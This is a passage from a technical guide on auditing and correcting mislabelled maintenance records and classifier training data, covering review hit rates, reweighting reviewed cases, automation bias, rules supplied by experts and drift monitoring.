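The method also misses errors that occur often and follow a pattern, because the classifier learns them. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found this in a collection of 400,000 scanned office documents that researchers use to test classifiers. Seven volunteers checked every label over about two years and found that 10.5% were wrong. Of all the documents, 3.8% clearly belonged in another of the 16 categories, and the rest of the 10.5% fitted no category or more than one.

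The best published classifier disagrees with the labels on only 1.2% of the test documents. Even if every disagreement exposed a wrong label, reviewing them all would find less than a third of the labels that have a clear correction. Fifty-four test pages contained only a notice that the image was not available. All 45 classifiers that the researchers trained on the original labels called every one of these pages an advertisement, because most such pages in the collection had that label. A maintenance archive could have the same problem if technicians have always filed seal leaks under "pump, other".

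#### Disagreement with similar records

The team can also compare each record with the records most similar to it and flag it if they share a different label. This needs no trained classifier, and the reviewer can immediately see the similar records as evidence. The easiest records to check are those with identical text but different codes, since at least one code is probably wrong if the machines are of the same type. But if technicians have consistently used the wrong code, similar records will all have it and the method will miss the error.

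#### Contradictions within the record

Reviewers can also find suspect labels without a classifier by comparing them with other fields, such as the parts list. A job labelled "inspection" is suspect if the technician drew a new bearing from stores, and so is one labelled as brake work that used only hydraulic hose. These checks can find habitual errors, because the parts list doesn't depend on how technicians choose codes. A mismatch doesn't prove that the code is wrong, since the technician may have returned the part unused or charged it to the wrong job. Engineers found many such mismatches in the cockpit-display study.

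Malyi and colleagues had a language model audit 13,960 system codes by comparing each code with the record's free text. It flagged 628 as suspect, and the workflow replaced 587 of them. In the later check of 800 records, the author rejected 35 (5.4%) of the 654 codes that the workflow had left unchanged. At that rate, about 700 of the archive's roughly 13,400 unchanged codes would be wrong, with a plausible range of 500 to 1,000. The audit may therefore have found fewer than half of the wrong codes, although its corrections were mostly good.

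### What a reclassification campaign yields

A team can estimate the hours a reclassification campaign will take from the number of flagged records, the time to check each label, the time to find the right replacement for a wrong one, and the hit rate, which is the share of flagged labels that are wrong. The table assumes 3,000 flagged records, 43 seconds to read each one and another two minutes to replace each wrong label.

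| How the team picks the records | Hit rate | Labels corrected | Hours | Minutes per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, from an archive with 10% wrong labels | 10% | 300 | 46 | 9.2 |
| Confident learning, at the rate in *Wake Vision* | 14% | 420 | 50 | 7.1 |
| Changed maintenance types, at the rate in Malyi and colleagues | 65% | 1,950 | 101 | 3.1 |
| Changed system codes, at the rate in Malyi and colleagues | 94% | 2,820 | 130 | 2.8 |

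For the wind-turbine records, the hit rate is the share of new labels that the author approved. The last two rows probably overstate the time, because a reviewer who agrees with a proposed label doesn't have to search for another.

A hit rate of 14% is hardly better than random checking in an archive where 10% of labels are wrong, but it would be very good where only 1% are. The team should therefore first estimate the archive's error rate from a random sample.

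Reviewer errors matter most when the hit rate is low. Suppose reviewers correct 90% of the wrong labels and wrongly change 5% of the right ones. At a hit rate of 14%, they would correct 378 labels and wrongly change 129, for a net gain of 249 at about 12 minutes each. At a hit rate of 94%, they would wrongly change only nine.

Generating suggestions for new labels takes much less time than reading the records by hand. Malyi and colleagues report total task times of less than seven hours for running their workflow on all 16,316 records, while a person reading the same records at 43 seconds each would need 195 hours. A team can check 100 flagged records before committing to a full campaign. If 14 of those labels are wrong, the share of wrong labels among all flagged records is probably between 8% and 22%, which is precise enough to decide whether to continue.

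A random sample can also predict the share of labels with errors reasonably well. Larson and Leach had earlier estimated from 16,000 documents that 9.8% of the training labels had errors, including documents that fitted more than one category. The full review of 320,000 training documents found 10.5%. Larson and Leach suggest that some errors, such as press releases filed under both "news article" and "presentation", become visible only when a person sees a whole category.

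#### Writing the definitions first

Reviewers can't correct labels consistently without written definitions, which the document collection had never had. Larson and Leach drafted definitions after reading 1,000 documents from each category. Bank cheques appeared under both "budget" and "invoice", making up 8.8% of the budget documents and 3.8% of the invoices. The new rule assigned all cheques to "budget". The researchers kept revising the definitions during the two years of checking, as reviewers found cases that the rules didn't settle.

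A maintenance team can do the same on a smaller scale by reading perhaps 50 records from each common code before the campaign starts. It should give each reviewer records from one code at a time, along with that code's definition. If a definition changes midway, someone has to recheck the affected records.

Mislabeled records in one category often belong in the same other category, which can save reviewers time. Of the letters that reviewers reclassified in the document collection, 84% became memos. If most wrong "inspection" labels in a maintenance archive should be "corrective", the team can start with inspections that used parts. It can also prioritize records that affect current decisions, such as jobs on machines still in service.

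### Retraining on reviewed cases

Reviewers' corrections can also improve the classifier. According to *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), a review of systems that sort software problems, many of these systems use people only to check results and don't train on their answers. But retraining on whatever reviewers have checked can introduce new errors, for three main reasons.

#### Reviewed cases are not typical

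Suppose reviewers check all 50 bearings labelled faulty and a random 95 of the other 950. They find nine faults among the 50 and most likely none among the 95. Faults then make up 6% of the reviewed cases but only 1% of all bearings. A classifier trained on the 145 cases without adjustment would learn a fault rate about six times too high.

The remedy is to weight each case by one divided by its chance of being reviewed. The 50 bearings get a weight of 1 and the 95 get a weight of 10, so together they represent 1,000 bearings with nine faults, close to the true ten. If the random sample includes the missed fault, it counts as ten and the estimated fault rate rises to 1.9%. Large weights therefore make the results less stable, and a bigger audit sample makes them more stable.

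Weighting works only if every case had some chance of review and the system recorded that chance. The team should also keep some audit cases out of training so that it can test the old and new classifiers on the same typical cases.

#### Reviewers confirm the classifier's mistakes

Automation bias can also corrupt the training data. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 250 of 1,000 deferred records, and reviewers accept half of these wrong labels. If they make no other mistakes, 125 wrong labels enter the training data as human-confirmed, all of them repeating the classifier's own errors. Testing the classifier against these reviewed labels would give an accuracy of 87.5%, although its true accuracy on the records is 75%.

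To avoid this, reviewers should label some cases before seeing the classifier's answer, and the team should use those cases for testing and prioritise them in training. A repair finding, where one exists, should replace the reviewer's label. The system can record the source of each label, such as a teardown, an independent judgement or a reviewer's acceptance of a suggestion, so that engineers can remove the least reliable group from the training data and see whether the classifier improves.

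#### Codes change their meaning

Retraining on several years of records mixes labels from different versions of the code list. A simple table can convert the old labels when two codes have been merged, but when one code has been split in two, a person or a program has to reread the records.

Malyi and colleagues used a fixed table to convert 123 old system codes into 99 new ones and kept the original codes alongside, which lets a later team undo a bad conversion. Under the old codes, work on the pitch system, which turns the blades, was recorded under either the rotor blades or the central hydraulics. The researchers wanted a separate group for it, so they used the language model to reclassify 1,105 records, and the workflow accepted new codes for 1,095 of them.

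The meaning of a label can change while the code list stays the same. Xue, Williams and Qiu (2011), in *Classification with imperfect labels for fault prediction*, point out that the line between fault classes depends on the experts' experience and on what the maintenance organisation can do. A workshop that buys a better vibration analyser may start to label slight wear as faulty when it used to label it healthy. Storing the date and the measurements with each label partly solves this problem. Engineers can then apply the current limit to old readings, or train only on records made after the change.

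### Choosing labels that improve the classifier

Review corrects labels that would otherwise cause immediate problems, while active learning selects the cases whose labels would most improve the classifier. The cases chosen for each purpose can differ.

Suppose a reading from a bearing on a critical pump fits two faults equally well. An analyst should visit the machine, because a wrong decision would be expensive. The resulting label will improve the classifier very little, since the next such reading will be just as ambiguous. Now suppose a plant installs 200 fans of a new type, none of them critical. Reviewing one fan's reading would save almost nothing that day, but labels for a few of them could improve the classifier's results on all 200.

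Choosing the most doubtful cases for labelling is a common form of active learning, but those cases may be near-copies of one another. Labelling twenty cases from one noisy sensor improves the classifier little more than labelling two. Soete, Rademaker and Van Hoecke (2024), in *A semi-supervised anomaly detection approach for detecting mechanical failures*, avoid this by grouping similar cases before an expert sees them. For each of several dryers and filters from the pharmaceutical industry, they trained an auto-encoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal readings but reproduces unusual ones poorly. The system flags the poorly reproduced readings and sorts them into groups that may correspond to failure types. Experts then label a small subset.

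Soete and colleagues report that this reduced labelling by up to 90%, though others should expect a smaller reduction. The method also depends on experts choosing a period when the machine was healthy. If a slow fault had already started, the network would learn to treat it as normal.

The review team has to divide its time among all three purposes. A team with time for 150 reviews might use 125 on cases chosen for expected savings, 15 on the audit and 10 on active learning. It should record the purpose of each review, because only the 15 audit cases can be used to estimate the error rate without weighting.

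#### Experts who supply rules

An expert can often explain why a label is wrong, and the explanation may apply to many other cases. In *Human-in-the-Loop Large-Scale Predictive Maintenance of Workstations*, Nikitin and Kaski (2022) built a system that uses such explanations to predict problems in office computers and servers. When an expert finds a wrong prediction, the system prompts the expert for a rule. For example, the rule might be that a computer with certain performance and memory alerts needs immediate attention. Someone then translates the rule into code by hand.

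For a new case, the system combines two scores:

final score = α × classifier's score + (1 − α) × score from the rules

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the classifier gets. A rule has more influence on cases that resemble the one that prompted it, which limits the damage if an expert stated the rule too broadly.

The researchers tested the system on data from 1,075 computers over 21 days.

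| | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| With 3 rules | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| With 5 rules | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| With 15 rules | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| With 20 rules | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Three rules made no difference to F1, but 20 raised it by 0.04. The 20 rules helped the system find more problems but also raised a few more false alarms. The test counted a computer as having a problem if it later produced an unusually large number of alerts, so the scores measure how well the system predicts bursts of alerts, not all of which disturb a user.

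In a nine-day field check, experts investigated between three and 26 predictions a day and contacted customers, which took about four hours a week. Most of the predictions led to a work ticket, and many of those matched a problem the user had noticed. Nikitin and Kaski suggest that the system could halve user complaints in the long term. This is a projection based on comparing more than three tickets a day with the usual six user requests.

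Rules are especially useful in maintenance because faults are rare. An analyst can write the zero-vibration rule mentioned earlier without waiting to collect training examples from 20 loose sensors. But rules need upkeep. The researchers' method for adding a new organisation tries the rules from the most similar organisation first and keeps those that improve predictions on the new organisation's past data. A plant could run the same test once a year and delete the rules that no longer improve predictions.

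### Drift and when to lower coverage

A classifier can become less accurate even when nobody has changed it. Engineers call this drift, and it can start when the machines, sensors, operating conditions or technicians' wording change.

The earliest signs of classifier errors appear in the data, before anyone knows whether the labels are wrong. More readings may lie far from the training data, a sensor may stop reporting, or unfamiliar words may appear in the records. The mix of labels may shift, or the review rate may rise from 15% to 25%. These signs are worth investigating, but they don't prove there are errors because they can have harmless causes, such as a cold week.

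A classifier may also be getting worse if reviewers overrule it more often or analysts find fewer of its alarms useful. Nikitin and Kaski recommend tracking the number of useful tickets per period, because a sudden change suggests a problem with the model. *Using Screenshot Attachments in Issue Reports for Triaging* (2023) describes a system at Softtech that checks its accuracy every day with an algorithm that looks for a lasting shift in the average. When accuracy starts to fall, the company retrains the classifier.

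Softtech can do this because wrongly assigned reports are sent back. A maintenance team learns about false alarms quickly but about missed faults slowly, so the count of useful alarms could look good even as the classifier misses more faults. The audit sample is the main protection against this.

Suppose the team audits 300 accepted cases a month and normally finds three errors. The number will vary by chance, so finding four or five is no cause for alarm. If the team lowers coverage whenever it finds seven or more, it will do so unnecessarily in about one month in 30. This rule would detect an increase in the error rate from 1% to 3% in about 79% of months, but an increase to 2% in only 39%. Acting on 15 or more errors over three months would detect the increase to 2% about 79% of the time, though more slowly.

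Some events justify lowering coverage before the next audit, such as a new type of machine, a replacement sensor, a revised code list or a missed fault that could have injured someone. The team should send cases from the affected machines or classes to review and keep coverage unchanged for the rest, because lowering it from 85% to 75% for everything would raise the workload from 150 to 250 reviews a day.

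The team can lower coverage by requiring a higher confidence score, but this catches the new errors only if they have low scores, which the team can check in the audit cases. If the classifier gives wrong labels with high scores to cases from a new fan, a person has to review every case from that fan until engineers have retrained the classifier. The new version should then run in the background, as in the pilot, and take over only after it passes an audit of fresh cases from the affected group.
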